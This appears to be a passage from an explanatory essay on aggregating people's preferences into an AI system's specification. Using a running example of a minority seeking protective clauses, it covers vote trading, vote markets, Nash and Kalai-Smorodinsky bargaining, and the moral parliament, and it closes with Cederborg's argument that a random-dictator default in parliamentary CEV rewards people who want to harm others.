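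If M2 were careful, it would prevent this by asking for 17 of N's votes on T, which would bring its total to 51. M1 could then not restore T even with the rest of N's votes. N would have no votes left that anyone wanted, and P would lose by 30 to 70. N should therefore settle both clauses before it hands over any votes. It can insist on this because M2 is better off supporting both protections than losing on T.

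N can also play the two blocs against each other. If M2 offers S alone, M1 can offer P and S to keep T, which leaves each member of M1 at +5 instead of −3. M2 can match that offer and still do better than it would without a deal. But if M1 and M2 agree to put T to an honest vote and offer N nothing, N can't win concessions from either. N's members also have to bargain as a group, because each of them is indifferent to T and might trade a vote for a small personal favour. A later section discusses whether N should be able to trade P away at all.

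### Trades that leave everyone worse off

The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that vote trading can hurt every member of a group even when each trade benefits both traders. Their example, as set out by Casella and Macé, has three voters and six proposals, here labelled A to F. The table shows what each voter gains or loses if each proposal passes.

| Voter | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total if all pass |
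|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |
| 3 | −4 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 | +2 |

Without trading, every proposal passes by two votes to one, and each voter ends at +2. Voters 2 and 3 then trade votes. Voter 2 helps defeat A, which voter 3 hates, and voter 3 helps defeat B, which voter 2 hates. Both rise to +4, while voter 1 falls to −4. Voters 1 and 2 make a similar trade to defeat C and D, and voters 1 and 3 do the same with E and F. All six proposals have now failed, and every voter is at 0.

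In each trade, both traders gain 2 units and the third voter loses 6. Every voter joins two trades and is left out of one, so everyone gains 4 and loses 6. Refusing to trade wouldn't help, because the other two could still trade with each other. If all three agreed to cancel their trades, each would be back at +2, and any pair could again gain by trading. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that the paradox also holds when each proposal needs a unanimous vote. Requiring everyone's consent to the whole package is different, because it would let the third voter block a harmful trade.

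The farmers face a milder form of the same problem. Each farmer weighs the benefit of a better road against his share of the cost of the other roads he has agreed to support. But he also pays for repairs that other farmers arrange without him, so the township spends more on its roads than the farmers who use them think is worthwhile.

Trading turns out better in the running example because N has so much at stake. When M2 and N make their first deal, M1 loses 684 units in total, while M2 gains 170 and N gains 660. But M2 and N would make the same deal however much M1 lost.

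Theorists have therefore asked how often the gains outweigh the losses. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) studies people who can offer to swap votes on two issues with an anonymous partner whose preferences they don't know. The trades usually reduce the group's total welfare. Jones also simulated committees using data on how strongly real voters felt. In the main model, everyone's strength of preference comes from the same distribution, so no group systematically has more at stake than the others. The result is therefore a reasonable warning about vote trading in general but a weak guide to what would happen to N.

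After reviewing the theory and experiments, Casella and Macé conclude that neither vote-for-vote trading nor vote markets reliably improve on majority voting. They are more hopeful about vote budgets. For N, though, either trading or a vote budget could turn out better, because equal credits secured only S, while a successful trade could give it both protections.

### Packages as hidden trades

A group can trade votes without negotiating if someone combines several clauses into one yes-or-no vote. A package of just P and S would fail by 70 to 30. If the organiser adds T, the package passes by 66 to 34, because M1 accepts a loss of 7 to gain 12. A company that drafts a complete specification and asks the public to approve or reject it could protect N in this way.

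The company could also use the package to pass something that nobody wants. If it added a clause that left everyone 1 unit worse off, each member of M1 would still gain 4 units overall and each member of N would gain 21, so the package would pass by the same margin.

Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia have shown that an organiser can use packages to pass proposals that leave every voter worse off. Casella and Macé illustrate the result with three voters and three proposals, where each proposal gives one voter 3 units and takes 2 from each of the others. All three proposals fail if the group votes on them separately. The organiser cuts each proposal in half and builds three bills, each containing halves of two different proposals. Two voters gain half a unit from each bill and the third loses 2, so every bill passes by two to one. Together, the bills enact all three proposals in full, and every voter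 ends up 1 unit worse off. A minority that relies on packages for protection therefore depends on the good intentions of whoever writes them.

### Selling votes for money

N could bargain with money even if it had no useful votes to offer. Casella and Macé describe a design by Tomas Philipson and James Snyder in which an organiser sets the prices, every member of the majority must agree to a sale, and those members share the proceeds equally. The minority can buy the decision if its total gain is greater than the largest individual loss in the majority multiplied by the majority's size. If one unit of utility is worth one unit of money to everyone, N could just afford to buy the decision on P, because its members would have to pay at least 280 (70 × 4) and P is worth 300 to them. If even one opponent stood to lose 5 instead of 4, N would have to pay at least 350 and the sale would fail.

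An open market has no such veto, but it may have no price at which the number of votes for sale equals the number that people want to buy. In another of Casella and Macé's examples, Ann and Alex would gain 12 and 10 from a proposal and Bob would lose 30. Bob needs only one more vote to defeat it. At a price of 11, Alex sells to him. Ann's vote can then no longer affect the result, so she would sell it at any price, and there are more votes for sale than Bob wants. Below 10, nobody sells, although Bob still wants a vote.

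Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, solve this problem by letting people choose at random between buying and selling, so that supply and demand match on average. In the equilibrium they find, whenever people trade any votes, one person ends up with a majority and decides the issue alone, so buyers are in effect bidding to be dictator.

*Democracy Undone* (Casella and Turban, 2014) extends the model to a minority and a majority whose members know which side they are on. Only the person with the strongest preference on each side tries to buy votes, and everyone else offers to sell, even to buyers on their own side. The minority always wins more often than it would under the sum rule. In a large electorate, the minority wins about half the time, however small it is.

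A 50 per cent chance of getting P would be much better for N than certain defeat. But a group of 5 per cent of the electorate would have the same chance of passing a clause requiring the AI to help identify members of N. In large electorates, the market also produces lower expected welfare than majority voting, and the loss is greater when the minority is smaller.

These results don't transfer neatly to N. Casella and Turban draw everyone's strength of preference from the same distribution, and their equilibrium may not exist if several people on one side care much more than anyone on the other. They also assume that nobody runs short of money. If the members of N were poor, the richest person who disliked P might outbid them.

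*Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2012) compared bargaining between group leaders with an open market in which everyone could trade votes. In the experiment, two minority members faced three majority members. As the theory predicted, the minority won too rarely when leaders bargained and too often in the market. Total welfare was still higher than under majority voting when leaders bargained, but lower in the market. The result favours organised negotiation, although groups of two and three can follow their leaders much more easily than groups of 30 and 70.

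Vote markets work badly partly because one extra vote can reverse a decision. Dimitrios Xefteris and Nicholas Ziros studied systems in which the outcome instead shifts in proportion to the votes on each side. When preferences are private and everyone is equally likely to be on either side, all voters can expect to do at least as well with trading as without it. Casella and Macé report that a laboratory test also found gains, although some participants lost. The benefit is less certain when people know each other's preferences, because the voter with the strongest preference on each side is again the only buyer.

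S would suit this kind of system, since a developer can put more or less effort into the services that N needs. P would not suit it, because an AI that refused 30 per cent of requests to identify a member of N, independently each time, would give the answer to 91 per cent of people who asked twice.

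## Bargaining and the outcome if talks fail

In vote trading, two blocs that form a majority can impose a deal on everyone else. Economists who study bargaining usually assume instead that every party must agree to a deal, and that the parties get a default outcome if talks fail. This gives N a veto, but N can no longer gain anything by trading its votes on T. If the default is a specification with none of the three clauses, M2 already has its favourite outcome and will refuse every change. If the default is the majority's choice, T alone, M1 is in the same position. N gets neither protection in either case, although it could have traded its votes on T for both under majority rule.

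### Nash's solution

The standard theory is the work of the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect to gain from the chance to make a deal. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He measured their utilities by their choices between lotteries, and he let them agree on a lottery as well as on a definite outcome. His solution follows from four conditions:

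- No other possible agreement would be better for both parties.
- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen leaves the agreement unchanged.
- Multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number leaves the agreement unchanged.

Nash builds the last condition into his definition of utility and states the other three as assumptions. Only one rule meets all four. If an agreement gives the parties utilities of u₁ and u₂, and the default gives them d₁ and d₂, they choose the agreement with the highest value of

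(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

among those that leave neither party worse off than the default. This is the Nash bargaining solution. With more than two parties, the formula multiplies all their gains.

The proof begins by choosing units so that each party gains exactly 1 from the agreement with the highest product. No other agreement can then have total gains above 2, because a lottery between the two, with a small chance of the other agreement, would have a product above 1, the maximum. The next step is to add imaginary options that make the choice symmetrical between the parties, without letting any total exceed 2. A gain of 1 each is then the only outcome that meets the first two conditions. By the third condition, removing the imaginary options doesn't change the result.

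Nash illustrates the rule with Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money.

| Item | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and receives everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. The sum rule would have left the ball with Bill, who values it more. The gains would then be 14 and 4, with a higher total but a product of only 56. The Nash solution gives Jack the ball because this raises his gain by 25 per cent and cuts Bill's by only 14 per cent.

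Suppose everything mattered ten times as much to Jack. The sum rule would give him every item except possibly the pen, which would be worth 10 to each of them. The Nash solution would stay the same because every product would be ten times as large, so under it a party gains nothing by caring more about everything. Caring more about one item than another does matter, because the party can trade what it values less for what it values more.

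The Nash solution avoids Robbins's objection because it doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. People also gain nothing by multiplying all their reported utilities by ten. But N loses its main argument, that P matters 2.5 times as much to a member of N as to an opponent, because the Nash solution doesn't use comparisons between people.

### An equal share of the possible gain

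*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four conditions also leads to a single solution for two people. It replaces Nash's condition about removing options with one about adding them. Under the new condition, if added options let one party get more at every level of gain for the other, that party should not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate this condition.

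In the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is the most it could get without leaving the other party worse off than the default. Bill's largest possible gain is 18 and Jack's is 8.5. An efficient deal can give each about 62 per cent of that, a gain of 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. The exchange is the same as Nash's, except that Jack has a 14 per cent chance of keeping the knife.

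These fractions don't depend on the units either. The method resembles equal-range scaling, but it measures each party's range from the default outcome instead of from the worst option. For N, the default therefore matters at least as much as the choice between the two solutions.

### How N comes to sell P

Now suppose only P and S are open to negotiation. N bargains with the other 70 people, who act as one party, and the two sides can't agree on lotteries. Some clauses may be entrenched, so an ordinary majority can't remove them, though the protected group may be able to consent to their removal. The table shows the outcome under each possible default, with utilities for one member of each side.

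| Default outcome | Each member of N | Each of the others | Change that benefits both | Final agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Neither clause | 0 | 0 | None | Neither clause |
| P only | +10 | −4 | Replace P with S | S only |
| S only | +12 | −3 | None | S only |
| Both clauses | +22 | −7 | None | Both clauses |

If the default includes neither clause, N has nothing to offer. P and S would each leave the other side worse off, so it refuses both, and it would still refuse if N valued them a hundred times as much.

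If P is entrenched and S is absent, N can offer to give up P in return for S. Each member of N goes from 10 to 12, and each of the others goes from −4 to −3. The product of the gains is 2 × 1 = 2. No other agreement benefits both sides, so N trades away its protection. The total for all 100 people rises from 20 to 150, which is an improvement under the sum rule, though keeping P and adding S would be better still, with a total of 170. A later section covers objections to letting N make this trade.

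P would very probably be lost even if the two sides could use lotteries. With lotteries and a formula that counted each side once regardless of its size, the Nash solution would adopt S for certain and keep P with a probability of 2.5 per cent. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would keep P with a probability of 4.5 per cent.

N sells P only if its members value S more. N would refuse if P were worth 13 to each member and S were still worth 12, but would still sell if P were worth 100 and S 120. An entrenched clause is therefore safest when the protected group values nothing else more.

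If both clauses are entrenched, no exchange benefits both sides. N loses at least 10 per person from any change, and the others have no clause to offer that N still wants. With the same preferences, N keeps everything under this default and gets nothing when the default is neither clause. A group of three with the same entrenched clauses would have the same veto as a group of 30.

### Choosing the default

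An AI developer could choose one of several defaults in case talks fail, such as the current model's behaviour, a specification without the disputed clauses, or no new model. Anyone who likes the default can refuse to move from it, so the choice of default can settle much of the dispute before talks begin.

Changing the default can also reverse the choice between two options, even when both parties prefer either option to the default. In an example from an online discussion of such bargains, the parties are two worldviews, one concerned with suffering everywhere and the other only with what happens nearby. The default is either the world's present course or the worst possible outcome.

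| Gains measured from | Option | First worldview | Second worldview | Product |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The present course | A | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| The present course | B | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| The worst possible outcome | A | 10,002 | 12 | 120,024 |
| The worst possible outcome | B | 10,004 | 8 | 80,032 |

The Nash solution picks B when the default is the present course and A when it is the worst outcome, although neither party's preference between A and B has changed. B gives the first worldview 2 units more than A, which doubles its gain measured from the present course but increases it by only 0.02 per cent measured from the worst outcome. In the second case, the second worldview's preference therefore determines the choice. The party with more to fear from the default loses influence. The sum rule picks A both times, because changing the default adds the same amount to the totals for A and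 B.

A minority that dreads the talks failing is in a similar position. N may want talks to start from a disastrous default to show how much its members need protection. But the Nash solution would then treat almost any agreement that avoids disaster as a large gain for N, and would give more weight to what the others want.

One way to keep the parties from fighting over the default is not to set one in advance. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2006) adapts Nash's conditions to two parties with no given default. The only solution that meets the adapted conditions chooses a reference point and an agreement together, to maximize the product of the two parties' gains from the first to the second. In the example without lotteries, both sides gain only if P is the reference point and S is the agreement. Nobody can then pick a default to suit themselves, but N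 still ends up without P.

Parties can also try to change what will happen if talks fail. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier theory to situations where threats can play a role. In the earlier model, neither person could affect the other without consent. That assumption doesn't fit choosing an AI system's values very well, because a majority that can set the values alone may be able to harm N without N's consent.

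### Whether people prefer the sum or the product

Surveys can test whether people find the product a fairer guide to compromise than the sum. In the experiment on health proposals introduced in the second section, Moore and colleagues collected 216 responses in each of four conditions to questions where the two rules disagreed. Each question offered three proposals, so random guessing would have picked each one about a third of the time.

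| Condition | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---:|---:|
| No charts | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |
| With charts, range over three conditions | 145 to 165 of 216 (67–76%) | 24 to 38 of 216 (11–18%) |

The charts were meant to make the numbers easier to compare. One type showed each proposal's sum as an area, and the other showed its product as a volume. Some participants saw one type and some saw both. People favoured the product even when they saw only the areas, so the charts alone are unlikely to have produced the result. They also preferred the product to the rule that helps the worst-off group most, and to versions of the sum rule with a penalty for inequality.

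The result without charts is less certain. When the same proposal was best by both the sum and the product, participants picked it in only 56 of 132 responses, compared with 85 to 100 of 132 with charts. Many people who saw only the numbers were probably confused or guessing. All the participants were adults in the United States, so their idea of a good compromise may not be common elsewhere.

The experiment also did not test the hardest part of N's case, because every proposal helped every group at least a little. But P leaves 70 people worse off than having no clause. If having no clause is the default, the product rule excludes P before it compares any products. Someone could therefore agree with the participants about sharing gains and still want the sum rule, or an entrenched clause, when a protection leaves others worse off.

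How often the rules disagree depends heavily on the data. Moore and colleagues found that they disagreed in 17 per cent of randomly generated cases and in 15 per cent of cases from a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas. In data from the Moral Machine, the study of self-driving cars discussed earlier, they disagreed in only 0.7 per cent of cases. Moore and colleagues regard these figures as rough estimates.

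### Strong minorities in coherent extrapolated volition

Some proposals for very advanced AI would give weight to strong preferences without fixing a bargaining rule in advance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that "a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity" might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. A muddled preference contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't have one.

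If none of the preferences were muddled, the 10 per cent would need to care more than six times as much per person to prevail under the sum rule. Members of N, outnumbered by 70 to 30, need to care only 2.33 times as much, and for P they care 2.5 times as much. But Yudkowsky wrote only that the minority "might" prevail, and he called his measure of muddle ad hoc. In his account, people support a wish more strongly when they have stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. Neither has to match what they stand to lose, since a calm member of N could be in more danger than an angry opponent.

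CEV is also meant to make it easier to stop something than to start it. Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, and he wanted the AI to need less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer people into one.

This could work well for P, which requires the AI to refuse a specific kind of help. If 30 per cent of people strongly object to that help, the AI has good reason not to give it. S requires the AI to take an action, and 70 per cent of people mildly object. CEV might therefore adopt P and leave out S, whereas the Borda count, equal-range scaling and quadratic voting with equal credits did the opposite. This is only a likely reading, because it assumes that N's objection survives extrapolation and that refusing to help counts as preventing something. An opponent could reply that P itself imposes a rule on people who want the information.

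In a later Arbital article, Yudkowsky applied the same idea to animals. He argued that animal-rights activists shouldn't need to take control of CEV to protect animals. Once superintelligence exists, he reasoned, most people would probably gain little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be enough to stop it. The argument is plausible if the majority has little at stake, the condition Dahl attached to letting an intense minority win. It is weaker for a practice that many people consider sacred or central to their way of life, unless further knowledge and reflection would change their minds.

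### The moral parliament

The animal example draws on the moral parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes it in detail for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person follows the result.

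In their example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and favours the pie. She has 30 per cent confidence in one that also counts vertebrates such as pigs, 10 per cent in one that counts all animals, including clams, and 20 per cent in one that forbids pork. If she followed the theory she found most likely, she would eat the pie, even though the other three theories, which together have 60 per cent of her confidence, count against it and more is at stake under them.

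Choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible would give Kira the linguine, but it would ignore how much is at stake for each theory. Maximising expected moral value takes stakes into account, but like the sum rule, it needs a common scale and gives extreme views great power. Newberry and Ord hope that negotiation can avoid both problems. The human-welfare delegates lose little if Kira skips the pie, so they could agree to it in return for votes on a question they care about more.

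They tentatively favour proportional chances voting, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Delegates for a minority therefore have something to bargain with even if no clause is entrenched. If the delegates represent people instead of theories, N has 30 of the 100 delegates. If the delegates vote on P and S separately and make no deal, each clause has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Each member of N can then expect 6.6 on average, and each of the others −2.1.

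Both sides can improve on this average by trading votes. N's 30 delegates agree to vote against P, and 30 of the others agree to vote for S. P then has no chance, while the chance of S rises to 60 per cent. The average rises to 7.2 for N and −1.8 for the others. N has again traded away its protection, though this time it gave up only a 30 per cent chance of getting it.

A small group that cares about animals would face a harder task than Yudkowsky's example suggests. With 5 per cent of the delegates, it would start with a 5 per cent chance of getting its way, and would have to gain the rest by trading its votes on other questions. This should be easy if the majority is nearly indifferent and the group has enough other votes to offer. The group might fail if many others were competing for the same delegates.

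According to a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Bostrom's original proposal used a random-dictator default, in which a lottery picks one party to get everything its own way if talks fail. Yudkowsky now rejects this default because it can give enormous bargaining power to people who want to harm others, as the next section explains.

### Deep democracy

*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) recommends a broader goal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. It is written for people who might like to align AGI to their own values but won't, whether because they lack the power, consider it coercive and undemocratic, or fear a race in which everyone tries to be first to build an AI with their own values.

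As an alternative, John proposes deep democracy, a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function." The outcome would depend on how many people care about something and how much they care. Unusual values would keep some place in the future even if 51 per cent of people disliked them. John also sees this as a form of moral hedging. If one moral theory determined everything and turned out to be wrong, all the value in the future could be lost, whereas under deep democracy other theories would also influence the outcome.

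This appealing idea doesn't settle which procedure to use. John names quadratic voting and bargaining theory as attempts to capture the ideal, which he describes as basically equivalent to an enlightened form of preference utilitarianism. In the running example, the sum rule adopts all three clauses, quadratic voting with equal credits leaves out P, and the Nash bargaining solution adopts nothing if the default has no clauses. Each procedure arguably takes account of everyone's values, but only the sum rule gives N its protection.

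John's promise that everyone's values will have some place is also easier to keep for a clause like S than for P, because a developer can adopt part of S.

### Trade between moral views

People who disagree about morality may be able to trade when there is plenty to divide. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about how good the future might be if only some people aim at what is morally best. Their analogy is a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money.

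Moral trades work in the same way. Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob starts recycling, Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Similarly, people with ordinary moral views might take the Milky Way, while a smaller group of utilitarians takes the other reachable galaxies. Each group could get almost everything it wants, since the first group has little use for distant galaxies.

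Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect some protections to require little sacrifice from the majority. Most people may care little about the welfare of digital beings, but if they would give up little by improving it, a minority that does care could pay them to do it. Advanced AI might make such deals easier by finding more of them and enforcing contracts that nobody can break. People with different views could also use the same resources to get what they each want. For example, those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

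These gains shrink when several groups want to use all resources for different, highly specific purposes. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. Forethought considers large gains especially unlikely between groups that always want more resources and value each additional unit as much as the last. Threats could also destroy much of the gains from trade.

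P resembles digital welfare in that each opponent would lose only 4 units from it. If N's members had money or resources that the others valued, they could trade them for P and still come out ahead. The coin collector's wish counts for so much because he is a multi-millionaire. A minority that starts without resources, votes or entrenched clauses can't bargain even for a protection that would take little from the others.

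## Bargaining power from the wish to harm others

The coin collector in the previous section got his coins by offering their owners something they wanted. A negotiator can also gain by agreeing not to do something the others dread. Thomas Cederborg found that one version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) gives the most power to whoever wants to do the most harm.

### How the advantage arises

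In parliamentary CEV, a delegate for each living person bargains in a moral parliament over what the AI should do. Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from misreading what people want. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, his argument has three premises:

- Delegates bargain as if a lottery will pick one person's vote and carry it out in full, although the AI never holds the lottery. This is a random-dictator default.
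- Some people want others to suffer for its own sake, for example because they believe that heretics deserve eternal torture.
- The worse the harm that such a person would choose, the more the others will give up to avoid even a small chance of it.

His example is Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If the others offer Bill nothing, his delegate votes to make them all suffer, and they have to treat that vote as having some chance of winning. To change the delegate's vote, they must offer Bill something he would prefer to that chance. Bill can ask for only something minor if he wants to inflict a minor harm, but he can ask for a great deal if he wants the AI to hurt everyone as much as it can.

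The concession that fanatics win can itself be a harm. In a longer version of the argument, fanatics agree to give up a small chance of the worst punishment an AI could devise if the heretics vote for a lesser punishment that is certain. In another variant, the fanatics spare any heretics who convert and vote to punish the rest. A fanatic in the running example might likewise offer to spare the majority, M1 and M2, if they let the AI persecute N.

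The danger hardly arises in the moral parliament's original use, where the delegates represent moral theories. A theory could require the AI to thwart another as much as possible, but few people would take such a theory seriously. Among billions of people, however, some will certainly want to hurt others.

### One person in a hundred

Yudkowsky put numbers on the problem in his 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else. That hell is worth −100 to each of the others, their own best outcome is worth +1, and an outcome with nothing good or bad in it is worth 0. If the other 99 per cent all agree on what is best, the lottery is worth

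0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

to each of them. They would therefore rather let the 1 per cent use every resource in some harmless way, which is worth 0 to them, than let the talks fail. If they disagreed among themselves, the lottery would be worth even less. For example, if each of them got only half of their best outcome when someone else in the 99 per cent won, it would be worth about −0.5, and they would accept some harm as well as losing everything else.

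The calculation shows the most that the others would concede, but a bargaining rule might require less. The Nash bargaining solution gives a more precise answer. Suppose one person in a group of 100 is a fanatic who would value having all the resources as much as creating the hell, and the other 99 value resources in proportion to the share they keep.

| Value of the hell to each of the others | Value of the lottery to each of them | Most they would concede | Fanatic's share if the rule multiplies all 100 people's gains | Fanatic's share if each side counts once |
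|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 0.98 | 2% | 1.01% | 1.5% |
| −10 | 0.89 | 11% | 1.1% | 6% |
| −100 | −0.01 | 100% | 2% | 51% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, the fanatic gets everything only if he can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If the rule multiplies all 100 people's gains, he gets 2 per cent, twice what he would get for an ordinary selfish wish. But under either version of the rule, his share rises with the harm he would choose, and a bad enough hell gives him everything.

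Even one person's hatred can lead N to give up its protections. With a lottery over P and S, each member of N gets 6.6 on average. Suppose one member of M1 would use a win to have the AI persecute N, leaving each member of N 1,000 worse off. His 1 per cent chance of winning lowers N's average by 10, to −3.4. N would then accept a specification with neither protection, which it would have refused before. Any persecution that left each member more than 660 worse off would have the same effect.

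### Bounded utilities and rare fanatics

One objection is that there may be a floor on how bad an outcome can be for someone. The lesser punishment may then be almost as bad as the worst possible one, and the heretics would have no reason to accept the first for certain to avoid a small chance of the second. Cederborg accepts that they would refuse in that case. But he thinks a powerful AI could devise something far worse than any punishment a human could understand, so the gap between the two would remain large.

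A floor does not solve the problem by itself, because Yudkowsky's −100 could be the floor. The result depends on how far down the floor is compared with how good the best outcome is. Someone who values the hell at −100 and the best outcome at +1 would refuse a gamble between the two if the chance of hell were more than 1 in 101. Many people would probably refuse a gamble with a much smaller chance of hell than that if the hell meant endless torture. But if the worst outcome were only as bad as the best is good, the others would concede at most 2 per cent of the resources.

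Another objection is that real fanatics are rare. If a share p of the population are fanatics, their hell wipes out the value of the lottery for everyone else when it is

(1 − p) / p

times as bad as the best outcome is good. This is 4 when one person in five is a fanatic, 99 when it is one in a hundred, and 999,999 when it is one in a million. Each time fanatics become ten times rarer, the hell has to be about ten times worse to give them the same power.

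The two objections are therefore much stronger together than separately. Without a floor, even one fanatic in a million could demand everything by wanting an outcome that is bad enough for the others. With a floor of −100, the others would concede only about 0.01 per cent of the resources to that fanatic. Cederborg replies, correctly, that the advantage always goes to whoever most wants to hurt others, whatever population the AI draws on, but this doesn't show that the advantage is always large.

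Nobody knows how bad the worst outcome could be. One critic of Cederborg's argument suggests that it may be less bad for artificial minds designed for happiness, because their pleasure could be about as intense as their suffering, while evolved creatures can suffer far more than they can enjoy themselves. The critic is not very confident about this, and it would not help the humans whose delegates are bargaining.

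### Whether the wish would survive reflection

CEV works from people's extrapolated wishes, so an AI might find no fanatics. Arbital gives two examples of hostility that reflection could remove. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, might change their mind on seeing how much of their motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

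As Heath explains in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* (1988), Harsanyi proposed a similar filter, which would exclude decisions that seem to result from rashness or strong excitement. It would exclude a mob's decisions but not those of someone who has calmly concluded, over years, that heretics deserve to suffer.

Some critics expect that no such believer would remain once everyone had reflected, because they think people who call for eternal torture are confused. Cederborg replies with an example of two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff thinks he does too, but he really wants other people to have the right morals, and he assumes they would agree with him if they knew more. When he learns that many well-informed people would still choose to eat meat, he decides they deserve punishment. More knowledge has made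 Jeff more dangerous, and in parliamentary CEV he would have more influence than a large number of people like Todd.

Jeff is invented, so his case shows only that this could happen. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more general reason for doubt in their essay for Forethought. They argue that if there are no moral facts independent of people's attitudes, correcting factual mistakes and contradictions alone won't bring everyone to the same view. People also have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far reflection may take them from where they started. A believer in eternal punishment could make those choices in a way that keeps the belief. Reflection would probably make fanatics rarer, but as the formula above shows, that is only a partial defence.

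### Leaving malicious wishes out

The group could instead refuse to count any wish to hurt others. Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice, but counts everything else the same people want. In his view, goodwill towards one person can never create a duty to help that person hurt someone else.

This could help N even when nobody is a fanatic. Suppose 10 of the 70 opponents of P dislike it only because they want to use the AI to find and harass members of N. If the group ignores that wish, the losses from P fall from 280 to 240, while the gains stay at 300. If the group also excludes those 10 people's votes on P under quadratic voting with equal credits, P passes by 192 to 185 instead of failing by 192 to 215.

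It is hard to decide which wishes are malicious. Most people want some punishment for murderers, and a fanatic thinks of punishing heretics in much the same way. In an ordinary consultation, people could also hide a malicious motive behind a respectable one. The 10 opponents of P, for example, could complain that the clause makes the AI less useful. The group would need a rule for telling malicious motives from respectable ones, and a majority that wrote the rule could use it to label a minority's demands as spiteful.

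Some economists would avoid this judgement by counting only each person's own welfare and ignoring what people want for others. They argue that counting those wishes too is double counting, because the welfare of someone with many well-wishers counts once for that person and again for each well-wisher. But this rule would also exclude Todd's concern for animals and the preferences of anyone outside N who supports P out of sympathy.

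Excluding some people's wishes may also make it harder for everyone to agree on a goal for the AI, and a fight over the goal could be catastrophic. The critic who raises this point thinks fanatics are too unpopular for it to matter. Cederborg objects instead that individuals would still have no real say over which of other people's wishes about them the AI adopts. A later section discusses his proposed remedy.

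### Without the lottery

In the 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, wrote that Cederborg's point was more than enough reason not to start from the random-dictator default. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, although he thought ordinary humans probably shouldn't attempt it anyway. His concession suggests that experts can overlook a serious flaw in a procedure that sounds fair.

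Fixing this by dropping the lottery and letting the delegates know that an ordinary vote will decide can lead to the opposite failure, which *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything, and they think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. That option beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote, so any rule that always elects such an option, known as a Condorcet winner, will choose it.

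Suppose 51 members of a group of 100 each gain 1 unit from persecuting the other 49, who each lose 1,000. The gains total 51 and the losses 49,000, but the persecution still wins under majority rule. Rules that can choose a lottery over several options don't help if they also follow the majority, because they give its favourite a probability of 100 per cent. The rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend for training language models would do this.

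The minority also can't escape by trading votes, because a majority that agrees about everything doesn't need anyone's help.

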